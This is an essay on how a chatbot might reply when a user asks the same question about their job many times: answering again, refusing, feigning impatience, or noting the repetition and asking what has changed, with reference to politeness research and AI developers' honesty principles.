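A chatbot can honestly answer the same question again, but if it rewords its earlier answer without saying so, the person may take it for a second opinion. Answering again is useful to someone who has new facts or didn't understand the old ones. It is also the kindest reply in the short run for someone who is isolated. An anxious person, though, may feel relieved for an hour and then ask yet again.

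A chatbot can refuse honestly by saying "I won't" instead of pretending that it can't. But a refusal may not stop the person from asking again. Cox and colleagues describe a study by Johnson and others in which softer wording made a refusal to a friend seem more polite but didn't necessarily deter the friend from asking again, and a chatbot's user can always open another service. Refusing is most harmful when the fifteenth message differs from the rest. If the person was about to add that the manager had threatened them, a refusal would cut off the conversation when it mattered most, and an isolated person might have nobody else to tell.

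Feigned impatience is a lie, because the model isn't tired. Anthropic's constitution rules out even white lies, and OpenAI wants its models to be truthful about themselves. Feigned impatience might still work on some people, since Cox and colleagues cite research in which impolite robots made people exercise harder. But unlike a friend's sigh, a programmed one shows only that a counter has reached a preset number. Once users know this, they have little reason to heed it. Until then, it will most hurt people who already think they are a burden, and they may stop asking about other things too. The pretended slips in *Polite But Boring?* were much milder, and they still annoyed people.

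A chatbot that notes the repetition gives the person the useful information in a sigh without pretending to be weary. The note is honest only if the count is right, so a chatbot that can't see the earlier chats shouldn't claim to remember them. Ending the note by asking what has changed makes it useful, because the answer helps distinguish people who need different things. If, for example, 40 of every 100 people who send a fifteenth message have a new fact to discuss, refusing fails those 40, and answering as usual gives the other 60 one more repetition. Asking what has changed adds one message for everyone, after which the 40 get their answer.

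This reply has drawbacks too. An anxious person may feel caught out, or may learn to make a small change each time to get another verdict. Gentle wording should help. Cox and colleagues mention a study in which people found a direct request less threatening, and complied more, when the speaker added that they were free to refuse. The chatbot could likewise say that it is happy to keep talking. It also shouldn't repeat the count in every message, or it will start to nag.

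The sixteenth message is harder to handle, because the person replies, "Nothing has changed, but what do you think?" The chatbot can say that its view is the same as on Wednesday and decline to argue the case again. It can then ask what the person would miss about the job, or whether someone who knows them well could talk it over this weekend. This avoids repeating the verdict while continuing the conversation, which is what an isolated user needs most.
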